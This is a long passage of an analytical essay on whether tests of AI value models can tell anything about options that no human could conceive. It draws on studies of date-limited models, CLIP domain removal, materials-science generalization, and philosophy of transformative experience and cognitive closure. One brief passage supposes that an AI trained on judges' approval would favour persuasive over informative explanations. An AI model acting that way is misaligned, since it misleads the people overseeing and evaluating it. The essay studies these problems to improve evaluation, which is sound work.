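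No published study appears to have tested a date-limited model's values on later options of this kind. The closest is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which put moral questions from old opinion polls to the model talkie. One question, from 1936, was about a married woman who earns money although her husband can support her. The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, which the model completed with a verdict and a reason.

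The researchers kept only questions that would have made sense before 1930, which excludes later inventions. They wanted to study people rather than the model, and had 240 participants predict the verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who predicted talkie's verdicts lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the other group hardly changed its rating. For each question, the researchers chose one answer that was coherent, brief and possible to guess, so the answers are not a representative sample of talkie's judgments.

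IVF may not be a clear example of an option that people of the period couldn't conceive of. In a 1923 lecture, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which children grow outside the womb, and talkie's training data may well include discussions of it. A better test would use several later practices and search the training text for earlier versions of each.

### Is later opinion the right answer?

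Even if the cutoff held perfectly, the researchers would have to decide which verdict on IVF counts as correct. The easiest choice would be to compare the model's verdict with the views of people today, much as *ProgressGym* rewards closeness to the values of later centuries. But agreement with later opinion is evidence of sound judgment only if later opinion is sound. A model that rejects IVF may have applied the values of its training text faithfully, and one that accepts it may have picked up modern attitudes from Claude.

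Later opinion can also differ because people have learned more facts. Someone in 1930 could reasonably have feared that children conceived in a dish would be unhealthy, but the first such child was born in 1978 and many healthy births followed. Researchers could distinguish new knowledge from a change in values by asking the model for its verdict with and without the later evidence about the children's health. If the evidence changes the verdict, the disagreement was at least partly about facts.

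Polls taken before and after a technology became real could show how well people's judgments of a description predict their judgments of the real thing. Pollsters would have to ask the same question both times, since "Should doctors help infertile couples?" and "Should scientists create babies in laboratories?" could draw different answers about the same procedure. Even then, a change in opinion wouldn't show that people had failed to understand the technology at first. Attitudes to married women in paid work changed greatly after 1936, although people already understood what such work was. Polls on IVF or organ transplants would therefore need comparison questions about older practices, to show how much opinion was shifting anyway.

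A test of generalization would ideally compare a model's answers with what people in 1930 would have concluded if somebody had explained IVF to them properly, but nobody recorded that. Yakura and colleagues suggest a smaller experiment that partly avoids this problem. Researchers could continue training a date-limited model on one person's writings up to some year, then compare the model's answers with what that person wrote later. The later writings would show what the person came to think, but not whether those views were right.

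### Removing a domain from pretraining

Researchers can also keep the training data modern and remove one subject, as they have with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify new images. CLIP did well on sketches and paintings, which many researchers took as a sign that it could generalize beyond photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing near-copies of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well. But if a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs and left sketches of other animals.

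In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole domain of renditions, such as sketches and paintings, from the training data. They labeled 19,000 training images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, trained classifiers on these labels, and used them to select 57 million photographs from about 200 million images. They set the threshold strictly enough that about 98 percent of the selected images in a labeled sample were photographs. They then trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on other sets of the same size, and removed mislabeled images from the tests.

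| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the original collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs was slightly higher. The number of images can't explain the drop, because it was the same in every set. The relative loss stayed about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. The model still generalized somewhat, since 17.8 percent accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. Part of that accuracy could come from leakage, because 2 percent of 57 million is more than a million images.

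A related experiment holds out only part of a domain. For example, a model might be trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, then tested on sketches of dogs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP generalizes only weakly to new combinations like this, and that how well it does so depends on the makeup of its training data.

The same method could test a value model. Researchers could remove everything about assisted reproduction from a modern text collection, then train one model on the remainder and another on an equally large unfiltered sample. They could then fine-tune both on the same moral judgments about other subjects. If both judged IVF equally well, a model would not need to have read about IVF to judge it. If the filtered model did much worse, much of the apparent generalization would have come from reading about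 IVF during pretraining. Unlike a model from 1930, the filtered model would have modern abilities, and researchers could compare its judgments with those of living people.

Drawing the boundary would be harder than it was for images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could rely mostly on texture, because photographs preserve fine detail and renditions usually simplify it. There is no equally simple rule for deciding whether an essay on adoption, cattle breeding or the purpose of marriage belongs to the subject of assisted reproduction. Researchers would have to remove the answers from the training data without also removing the moral ideas that the model is supposed to apply.

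The size of CLIP's drop is also a poor guide to what would happen with values. CLIP had to recognize sketches without any explanation of what a sketch is, whereas a language model would receive a description of IVF in the question and might be able to apply what it had learned about parenthood and medical risk.

### What the experimenters still understand

In all these experiments, the experimenters must understand the options beyond the lower limit to write and score the test. The results therefore concern generalization from one level of human understanding to another, or from a weak model to a level that humans can check.

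The limits in these experiments also differ from a true limit on what humans can conceive. Someone in 1930 had not heard of IVF but could have understood it after a short explanation, and a model without sketches in its training data could learn to recognize them from examples. No explanation would help us understand an option that no human could conceive. A small model labeling difficult chess puzzles is closer to that case, since repeating the rules would not make it a strong player. But it still gives a move for every puzzle, and some are right, whereas people could give no informed labels for an option they could not understand.

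Researchers could look for a trend by widening the gap between the judge and the model step by step. Burns and colleagues did this and found that, with the teacher held fixed, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess. Even a favorable trend might not continue past the human level, because the students' pretraining text contains human-level answers but nothing better.

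An experiment could remove that advantage by combining two of the designs. Researchers would remove all expert discussion of a subject from the pretraining data, train a large model on the rest, and supervise it with a small model's labels. If the large model still surpassed the small one by a wide margin, it could not have done so by recalling expert answers. Researchers would need the right answers to measure that margin, so they could run the experiment only on questions that people can settle.

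## Arguments that some options lie beyond human conception

Some philosophers and scientists argue that certain options are much harder to conceive of than IVF was for a reader in 1930, and that people could not judge these options even if they were given a description.

These arguments are easy to confuse because "inconceivable" can mean several things. One way to separate them is by what people would lack when they tried to judge an option.

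| What people lack | Example |
|---|---|
| The idea | Surgeons had transplanted kidneys for decades before anybody proposed, in the 1980s, that two patients with incompatible donors could swap them |
| The ability to find the option | A computer matches 30 donors with 30 patients so that every transplant is compatible |
| Background facts | Someone in the tenth century sees a drawing of an air conditioner |
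| Experience | A childless person wonders whether having a child would be good for them |
| Concepts | None is possible in human terms, but a single-celled organism that cannot have the idea of a question is a rough comparison |

If people miss an option because nobody has thought of it or because there are too many possibilities to search, they can still evaluate it once somebody describes it. Any doctor can see why swapping donors helps. Nobody could go through all of the roughly 2.7 × 10^32 ways to pair 30 donors with 30 patients, but doctors could check a proposed set with 30 compatibility tests. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, notes that even an AI less competent than people overall could surprise them by searching possibilities they handle badly.

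### When people lack the facts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, describes a property he calls strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this property relative to us if it knows facts we don't and can use them to form plans we wouldn't expect to work, even after reading the plans in full. His example is a drawing of an air conditioner, which would have puzzled a tenth-century reader however carefully they studied it. Arbital describes such plans as options that we "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand".

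Someone in the tenth century who wanted a cooler house could have thought of building it in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room, and would have understood both plans. An air conditioner works because compressing a gas heats it, letting it expand cools it, and electricity can drive the compressor. Someone at that time who drew the exact blueprint by chance would have had no reason to build it without learning these facts.

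This differs from the ordinary difficulty of predicting a stronger player. Nobody could reliably predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at least as well as it did, but its opponents knew all the rules of chess, so they could see afterward how a move had won. The tenth-century reader doesn't know the rules that make the machine they are reading about work.

Strong uncontainability depends on the domain. An opponent that can't affect anything outside the game can't beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky gives two kinds of argument for expecting strong uncontainability in richer domains. One is that some domains are complicated and poorly understood. Human psychology is an example, and many of the ways people have found to exploit it came as a surprise. The other is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen twentieth-century technology, although they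 had the same kind of brain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if our generation were the first to know all the important laws of nature.

People do, however, understand some domains well enough to rule things out. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Yudkowsky also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations. The lack of any sign would be even harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, so it is weak evidence that no such physics exists.

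The historical argument makes it likely that some effective plans would look useless to us. It is weaker evidence that we couldn't judge their results. A tenth-century householder who didn't understand an air conditioner could still have stood in the cooled room and liked it. When an option is easy to try and its effects appear quickly, people can judge it from a demonstration, even if they lack the facts needed to understand how it works.

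But a demonstration reveals only the effects that someone can notice. Many twentieth-century air conditioners contained chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer if they leak. The engineers who introduced these gases around 1930 did not know this, and chemists worked it out only in 1974. The householder would have approved of the cool room without knowing to ask about the ozone layer.

### When people lack the experience

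Childless people deciding whether to have a child can learn a great deal about what usually happens, from broken nights to school fees. But Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that they cannot know what being a parent will be like for them, and therefore cannot know how good it will be.

Paul compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about color. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Before that, Paul argues, Mary couldn't have known whether she would find red delightful or terrifying. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it.

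In standard decision theory, a person choosing an act *a* considers its possible outcomes *o*ᵢ and calculates the expected value

$$EV(a) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid a)\, V(o_i)$$

where *P* is the probability of an outcome and *V* is its value to that person. Uncertainty usually affects the probabilities. Paul's claim is that prospective parents lack the values. Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help them. For example, the maximin rule picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad, but nobody can apply it without knowing how bad the outcomes are.

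Paul's argument covers only choices that people make by imagining what an experience would be like for them. She sets moral considerations aside. A childless judge may be unable to predict how fulfilling a particular couple will find parenthood, but still be able to say that abandoning a child is wrong.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. For example, most of us have never spent a year in solitary confinement, but we can be confident that it would be bad. They also imagine a free fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an experience they have almost certainly never had. Because thousands have tried it and all of them valued it greatly, a new visitor has good reason to go in.

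Mixed reports can be useful too. In another of their examples, half of the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. Suppose liking it is worth 10 to Mary and nausea is worth −4. The expected value of trying it is then 3. Dougherty and colleagues point out that people can also observe what others choose, or compare a new experience with familiar ones that resemble it.

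The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Paul's answer to such replies. She says that someone who relies on other people's reports is no longer choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that an authentic choice about one's own life requires one's own valuation. This may be a good answer for a couple deciding whether to have a child, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know which option is better, since a correct estimate is useful whether or not it is authentic.

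A more serious problem is that the reports may come from the wrong people. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will belong to can't simply assume that she has a 50 percent chance of finding birth miraculous. With an unfamiliar experience, people may not know which groups matter.

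Other critics deny that the experience is so unfamiliar. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives a person some idea of parenthood. Amy Kind argues that someone with a good enough imagination can imagine it by building on the experience of babysitting. Paul replied to Harman that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both arguments work least well for extreme changes, such as gaining a new sense. Someone born deaf, for example, has little experience to build on when imagining what it is like to hear music.

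An experience can also change what people want. In a 2014 talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it and say it is wonderful. Their reports are unanimous, as with the Mystery Closet, but they come from people who now have vampires' preferences.

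Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose your present self rates becoming a vampire at −20 relative to staying human, and your vampire self would rate it at +60. The weighted average is +20 if both selves get equal weight, but −4 if your present self gets 80 percent of the weight. Even someone who could predict both ratings exactly would have to choose the weights. Paul objects that the method treats a future self like another person. It also isn't clear that the two ratings are on the same scale.

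The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that we may be as unable to imagine a posthuman life as chimpanzees are to imagine ours. He defines a posthuman as a being whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacities greatly exceed what any current human could attain without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be very good for us to become posthuman, although other posthuman lives might be wretched.

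No one has lived such a life, so the reply based on testimony fails for whoever goes first. Bostrom relies instead on things that people already value, such as health, understanding and the enjoyment of music, and it would be odd if having more of them stopped being good exactly at the human limit. This argument is reasonable for a healthy life of 200 years, but it gives much less guidance about pleasures or relationships that resemble nothing in human life. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* adds that, as in the vampire case, radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged whether it had been a good idea.

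### When people lack the concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn describes a limit on human thought that neither experience nor teaching would remove. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or theory. He believes that humans are closed to the property that explains how the brain produces consciousness. The explanation itself is not mysterious, he thinks, but it belongs to a science that our minds cannot reach.

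Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that a theory may be very hard to grasp intuitively and still be accessible to people. For instance, physicists use quantum mechanics successfully, although hardly anyone claims they can picture what it describes. The difficulty of imagining how brain cells could produce a feeling therefore doesn't show that scientists will never have a correct theory of it. Even if McGinn is right that consciousness is beyond human understanding, that would not show that many other subjects are too. Consciousness alone could still affect the worth of some options, such as creating a new kind of mind whose capacity to suffer nobody could determine.

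The physicist Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, makes a broader case that separates what people cannot conceive of from what they merely cannot know. Nobody will ever find out how many cells a particular dinosaur had, for example, but we understand the question. Wolpert is interested in ideas that humans cannot even formulate but that may be essential for understanding reality. He compares us to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has no answers to our questions about the universe and no concept of a question.

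Part of his argument is evolutionary. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors little more mental ability than they needed to survive in the African savanna and forest. If fully understanding reality takes some further ability that neither helped them survive nor came as a by-product of one that did, we should expect to lack it.

Humans have acquired abilities that their ancestors on the savanna didn't need, such as proving theorems. Wolpert suggests that language, writing and technology built on one another and greatly extended what people could do with the minds they already had, but he doubts that this added any fundamentally new kind of thought. However, his evolutionary argument shows only what would follow if humans lacked some necessary ability, and nobody has independent evidence that they do.

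He also offers a statistical argument. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none could fully understand reality, since none could understand even our science. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if the previous *n* cases were all alike, the probability that the next will be like them is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If *n* is a billion, the probability that humans also fall short is within about one in a billion of certainty. Wolpert calls the argument crude. It ignores that humans differ from other species in their ability to understand, which is what matters here. The same formula would make it almost certain that humans can't do algebra, since no other species can.

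His argument from language is harder to dismiss. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, such as the five symbols in "1 + 1 = 2". Every proof is a finite sequence of such strings, and physicists express their theories in mathematics. Human language has the same form, and our ancestors developed it for talking around a campfire. It may be luck that a tool for conversation can also express everything about the universe. But perhaps we notice only the parts of reality that the tool can express, just as an ant that described the world in chemical trails might be impressed by how well the trails worked.

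Wolpert considers forms of mathematics without this restriction, such as proofs made of infinitely many symbols. Mathematicians have studied some of these, but they define and discuss them in ordinary finite sentences. He concludes that we can refer to such structures without being able to conceive of them. In the same way, people can write the phrase "an option that no human could conceive" without knowing what the option is.

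One could object that he refutes himself, because his essay is also a finite string of symbols. If such strings cannot capture all of reality, they may leave out something that undermines his argument. He accepts that his argument may be incomplete and compares his position to that of mathematicians. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians still trust their theorems, because the possibility of a hidden contradiction is not a reason to believe that one exists.

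This fairly answers the charge of self-refutation. But the same standard applies to his main claim, since the mere possibility of inconceivable ideas is not a reason to believe they exist either. The case for them has to rest on his evolutionary and linguistic arguments, which make such ideas plausible but don't show how many there are or whether they would matter to anyone's choices.

An option belongs in this category only if something humans cannot represent makes it better or worse overall, so that they lack the concepts to judge it. An incomprehensible mechanism is not enough. If a treatment cured a disease in a way no human could ever understand, people would still understand being cured.

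### The case that humans can understand anything

Deutsch (2011), in *The beginning of infinity*, argues that there is no limit in principle to what people can explain. Part of his argument comes from computer science. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. People can follow any program step by step, using notebooks and machines when they run out of memory or patience. He concludes that a more advanced mind could be faster than ours or have more memory, but could not have a kind of understanding closed to us. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab summarizes his conclusion in the phrase "universal explainers".

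Deutsch's argument directly addresses missing concepts and exposes a weakness in Wolpert's comparison with ants. Finite strings of symbols can encode any computer program, but nobody has shown that an ant's chemical trails can. If everything in nature is computable, human language may have crossed a threshold that the ant's signals did not. Wolpert anticipates this and questions whether finite strings can describe everything in the physical universe. Neither can settle the matter by observation, because any phenomenon they could describe to each other would already be expressible in words.

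A person can also follow a program without understanding it. Someone who carried out one instruction per second would need about 32 years for a billion instructions, which a modern processor completes in less than a second. They might end up with the right answer and not know why it was right. Deutsch would say that they could then look for an explanation. They could, but universality guarantees only that they can reproduce the calculation, not that its explanation will fit in a human mind. Fourmilab's review counts intellectually superior descendants among the tools that people might build to find explanations. If only those descendants understood an option, present-day humans still could not judge it.

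Deutsch's position is compatible with the other obstacles in the table. He expects people to lack ideas and facts until they discover them. Having an explanation may also be no substitute for having the experience. Mary had every physical explanation of color, but on the usual reading she still did not know what red was like.

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, raised a different doubt in 1974 by asking what it would mean for other beings to have concepts that nobody could translate into ours. To have reason to think that their sounds or marks are a language, we have to interpret at least some of them as claims about a world we share, and assume that many of those claims are true. If we could translate nothing, we would have no grounds for saying that they were describing the world, let alone describing it truly with different concepts. Davidson also doubted that partial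 failures of translation could show that others have different concepts. He argued that when others say something strange about a shared world, no clear line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

His doubts apply only to options for which people lack the concepts. Everyone agrees that a tenth-century language could be extended to describe an air conditioner. His doubts are also most persuasive about beings whose thought is entirely foreign to ours, and Wolpert doesn't need to claim that such beings exist. People can talk even though a paramecium cannot recognize their speech as language.

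Thomas Nagel made a similar argument in 1986 by imagining people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They could talk about animals, games and weather, and adults could translate nearly everything they said, but they could never understand Gödel's theorem. If no adults existed, a philosopher among them might wrongly argue that the idea of truths beyond their understanding made no sense. An adult could tell these people that one plan was better than another, and they could repeat the sentence correctly but never learn what made the plan better.

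## Does evidence from human-written scenarios carry over to such options?

Suppose Wolpert is right that some options lie beyond human concepts, and a value model has passed every held-out test its developers could devise. There is a short argument that the developers still know nothing about how the model would rank those options.

1. A person has to understand every scenario in a human-judged test well enough to judge it.
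2. Nobody could understand certain options well enough to judge them.
3. So no human-judged test contains those options.
4. So a model's test score is no evidence of how it would rank them.

Step 1 describes the conception limit, which is that human-judged tests can cover only what people can conceive. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3.

### The missing premise

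A test never contains most of the cases people want to learn about. Kidney tests leave out hip surgery, and no test contains the exact situations that will arise next year. If a score were evidence only about the scenarios in the test, nobody would have a reason to run the test. Step 4 requires the further assumption that generalization stops at the conception limit, so that a model's accuracy on options people can judge is unrelated to its accuracy on options they can't.

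People can check a computer's multiplication by hand only for fairly short numbers, but they trust it with thousand-digit numbers too, mostly because they understand the method and know it treats every digit alike. Nobody understands in comparable detail how a large neural network ranks options, so developers have to rely much more on test scores.

The earlier calculation with 12 withheld domains shows how much a tester could learn from scores. Suppose the tester initially considers three hypotheses equally likely, and the model then passes in all 12 domains.

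| Hypothesis about the model | Before testing | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|
| It works on all options | 33% | 44% |
| It works on every option people can judge and fails on the rest | 33% | 44% |
| It fails in a random tenth of familiar domains and on every option people can't judge | 33% | 12% |

The probability that the model works beyond the limit has risen from 33 to 44 percent, so step 4 is too strong. But more testing could never raise it above 50 percent, because no test can distinguish between the top two hypotheses. For a tester who initially thought the second hypothesis nine times as likely as the first, the probability could never rise above 10 percent.

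The starting odds therefore matter a great deal, and a sensible choice of odds depends on why people can't judge the option.

### Unknown means and new kinds of value

An unfamiliar mechanism makes an option's results harder to predict, but it doesn't change how good those results are. If a value model has learned sound standards for pain and health, those standards still apply. Its ability to predict the results of such options is untested.

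Researchers can test that part separately. They could describe each treatment to the model only by its mechanism and to human judges only by its results, then compare the two rankings. Someone has to try the treatments first, and the judges need to hear about every effect that matters.

The conception limit is a bigger problem if the option has a feature that affects its value and that no human can represent. Let *x* stand for the features people can represent and *z* for the one they can't, and suppose the value of an option is

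$$v(x,z) = f(x) + g(z)$$

with *g*(0) = 0. If *z* is zero in every scenario that people have judged, even a perfect score tells the tester only about *f*. The function *g* is as free as the interaction term in the bluffing example, with the difference that nobody can add the missing case to the test.

The model might still have some basis for ranking such options. A person who was born deaf doesn't know what music sounds like, but can see that it would be wrong to destroy a musician's only recordings, because the musician cares about them. Applying the rule "give weight to what the people affected care about" doesn't require understanding what makes music valuable. A model that had learned this rule from ordinary cases could apply it to a feature that no human understands, as long as somebody affected had preferences about it. The rule helps less when the option changes what those affected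 will want, as in Paul's vampire example, or determines who will exist.

### Concepts that come apart

New conditions can also make existing concepts hard to apply. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function normally stopped within minutes of one another, so doctors rarely had to decide which of them determined whether someone was alive. Mechanical ventilators changed this by keeping patients' hearts beating after their brains had permanently stopped working. Surgeons then needed to know whether such patients were dead before removing their kidneys for transplant.

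Let *h*, *b* and *c* stand for heartbeat, breathing and brain function, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Consider the rules of the form

$$\text{alive} = \alpha h + \beta b + \gamma c, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

with no negative weights. In every case where the three go together, all of these rules give 1 for the living and 0 for the dead. For the patient on the ventilator, *h* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, so the answer is α + β, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A value model trained and tested on cases from before ventilators could have learned any of these rules and scored 100 percent.

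Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, calls this problem model splintering. In his account, an agent moves from a coarse description of the world to a finer one, and several natural ways of extending its old values to the new description conflict. This is a special kind of distribution shift, in which people may not know the right answer either. In a more ordinary case, a classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may misjudge a white cat, but the people who trained it know it's a cat.

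Armstrong expects the concept of happiness to splinter. Happy people today usually have friends, reasonable health, memories and a continuous sense of who they are, but technology might one day separate these. He thinks there is no answer yet to whether a being without continuous experience could be happy. People would have to choose how to extend the concept, although some extensions are clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

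He also distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. More human judgments can fill in the missing detail. But if the preferences are undefined, a test has no correct answer to compare the model's answer with, unless some moral truth exists independently of what people would choose.

Many countries now treat the permanent loss of all brain function as death. People could decide this because they could see which features no longer occurred together. For an option beyond human concepts, they might not know that any features had stopped occurring together.

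Armstrong suggests that an AI should become more cautious, or ask people, when its values splinter. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut similarly argues that distribution shift is inevitable in general settings and that no reward function fixed in advance can handle the resulting uncertainty, so he wants research on detecting the shift. An AI may notice that an option is unfamiliar without knowing how good it is. Testers can check this ability on known cases, for example by seeing whether a model trained on pre-ventilator cases becomes more cautious about the ventilated patient. But asking people doesn't help when they can't judge the option. The AI could then only turn it down, losing whatever good it offered.

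### Extrapolating from strangeness

Testers might try to approach the limit gradually. They could sort their scenarios by strangeness, measure accuracy at each level, and extend the trend to levels that people can't judge. Suppose a model scores 94 percent on ordinary scenarios (level 1), 91 percent on odd ones (level 2) and 88 percent on very strange ones (level 3). A straight line through these points loses 3 points per level. But for any value of *k*, the curve

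$$A(s) = 97 - 3s - k(s-1)(s-2)(s-3)$$

also passes through all three, because the last term is zero at levels 1, 2 and 3. The table compares the straight line with the curve for *k* = 0.1 and with a model that drops to guessing after level 5.

| Level | Straight line | Curve | Sudden collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| 2 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 3 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 4 | 85 | 84.4 | 85 |
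| 5 | 82 | 79.6 | 82 |
| 6 | 79 | 73 | 50 |
| 8 | 73 | 52 | 50 |

The line, the curve and the sudden collapse all fit the measurements equally well. Adding level 4 would hardly help, because the line and the curve differ there by 0.6 points, and even 2,000 scenarios would leave a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The sudden collapse matches the line exactly until the drop occurs. A preference for simple trends favors the line, but that preference comes from experience with trends that people could observe to the end.

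Even if the trend is a straight line, three measurements don't determine it precisely. With 500 independent scenarios per level, the predicted accuracy at level 8 could be anywhere between about 62 and 84 percent.

The decline may also come entirely from the judges' mistakes. Suppose the model is right 97 percent of the time at every level, while the judges are right 97, 93.5 and 90 percent of the time at levels 1, 2 and 3 because strange cases confuse them. With two options, the model agrees with the judges when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, this happens at level 3 with probability 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10, or about 88 percent. The same calculation gives 94 and 91 percent for levels 1 and 2, so a model that never got worse would produce the scores in the example. If the model instead shares the judges' confusions, its scores will overstate its accuracy.

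To use the trend, testers would also have to rate how strange an inconceivable option is, but if they can't understand the option, they can't tell whether it belongs at level 8 or level 80.

### When a strange test is familiar to the model

How strange something seems to people may not match how unfamiliar it is to the model. Researchers can check this unusually thoroughly in materials science because they can calculate the right answers. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model to predict a compound's formation energy, a measure of its stability. They built more than 700 tests, each withholding one group of materials, such as all those with a certain element or crystal symmetry.

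Most of the tests were easy. The researchers withheld one element at a time from a large database, and their best neural network scored above 0.95 in 85 percent of the tests. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A much simpler model based on decision trees scored above 0.95 in 68 percent. The serious failures mostly involved a few nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

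To find out why, Li and colleagues projected the models' internal representations of materials onto a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training materials covered the area around each test material. In one test, models trained only on materials with up to four elements had to make predictions for those with five or more. On the map, 92 percent of the test materials lay in areas that the training data covered well, so the models were mostly interpolating between known examples, although earlier researchers had presented success at this task as a sign of an emergent ability. When the researchers withheld oxygen compounds from training on another database, 87 percent of those compounds fell outside the covered areas. Predictions for that 87 percent scored close to 0, while predictions for the rest scored above 0.9.

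More training data improved interpolation but did not reliably improve extrapolation. As the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 materials, predictions for the withheld fluorine compounds got worse. In the largest database, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million.

A developer of value models could make the same mistake by testing on stories about aliens or uploaded minds. These stories seem far from everyday life, but if each is about a broken promise or an unfair division, the model may be interpolating among ordinary human conflicts. Its success would then be weak evidence of how it would judge options with new kinds of value, the hardest of which might look unremarkable, as oxygen did.

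Even on the hydrogen compounds, the network's predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the right answers, and on the oxygen compounds the correlation was 0.9. The network got the energies wrong but put many materials in roughly the right order, which is what a value model needs to do. Researchers can also measure how far an option is from the training data without understanding the option, so they could at least flag it as unfamiliar to the model. But in the study this distance was only a rough guide to errors in individual materials. It would also fail if the model's representation left out the feature that mattered, because the option would then look familiar.

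### Scenarios and explanations from AI

AI can write the scenarios instead of people. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. One request is about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy urban ones. The values came from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, which allows about 5.5 million pairs, more than any team of human writers could cover.

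The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). In more than 70,000 cases the models diverged sharply, with some favoring a value and others opposing it. Claude models did most of the scoring, which Zhang and colleagues name as a possible source of bias. They suggest human feedback as future work, but at two minutes per request, people would need 10,000 hours to judge them all.

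AI can help by writing scenarios that people could understand but haven't thought of or had time to search for. Zhang and colleagues' requests are of this kind, because they combine values from human conversations. If an AI wrote a scenario that no human could understand, another AI would have to judge it, and testers would learn only whether the value model agreed with the AI judge. To trust the judge, they would have to check it on cases that people can judge and assume that its accuracy carried over to the rest, which is the same assumption they were trying to test.

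AI judges also disagree on cases that people understand. When three models assessed whether responses complied with OpenAI's published specification, their agreement was only moderate (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Disagreement can still reveal errors, because if two models rank the same options in opposite orders, at most one is right. People can notice that conflict without understanding the options. Agreement is less informative, since models with similar training can make the same mistake.

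An AI could instead explain unfamiliar options to human judges. This would let people judge more options where they lack only facts or mental capacity. Wolpert notes that people can hold only about seven items in working memory. If an option involved forty interacting considerations, an AI could organize them into groups that a judge could compare one at a time. It would still be harder to check that the grouping had left nothing out than to check each comparison.

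Explanations can't do the same for missing concepts. Suppose an AI says that a certain kind of life is good "in something like the way that music is good". A judge who approves is approving of a life with something like music in it. If the comparison leaves out what makes the life valuable or terrible, the test has recorded a judgment about a different option. Training an AI on the judges' approval would also give it an incentive to choose persuasive explanations over informative ones. A second AI could argue the opposite side, but that only helps if the judge can tell which of them is right.

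### How far to trust people on outlandish cases

People's judgments about scenarios may become unreliable long before the scenarios become impossible for them to conceive. Philosophers have argued about this for decades because they often test moral principles on imaginary cases. In 2011 Jakob Elster examined two objections to using outlandish cases. He rejected the objection that principles meant for this world don't need to give the right answer in stranger worlds. He took more seriously the worry that people can't apply their intuitions to such cases.

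*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) defends the method and compares its weaknesses to those of social science experiments. An experiment lacks internal validity if something other than the intended cause produced the result, and external validity if the result doesn't carry over to other settings. For example, an imaginary case might describe a hospital that kills one healthy person, chosen by lottery, to save five patients with the organs, and stipulate that nobody will ever find out or be afraid. A reader who condemns the hospital may not have accepted that condition, and may be responding to the fear that such a lottery would cause in real life. The paper argues that such problems occur but aren't a decisive objection to imaginary cases.

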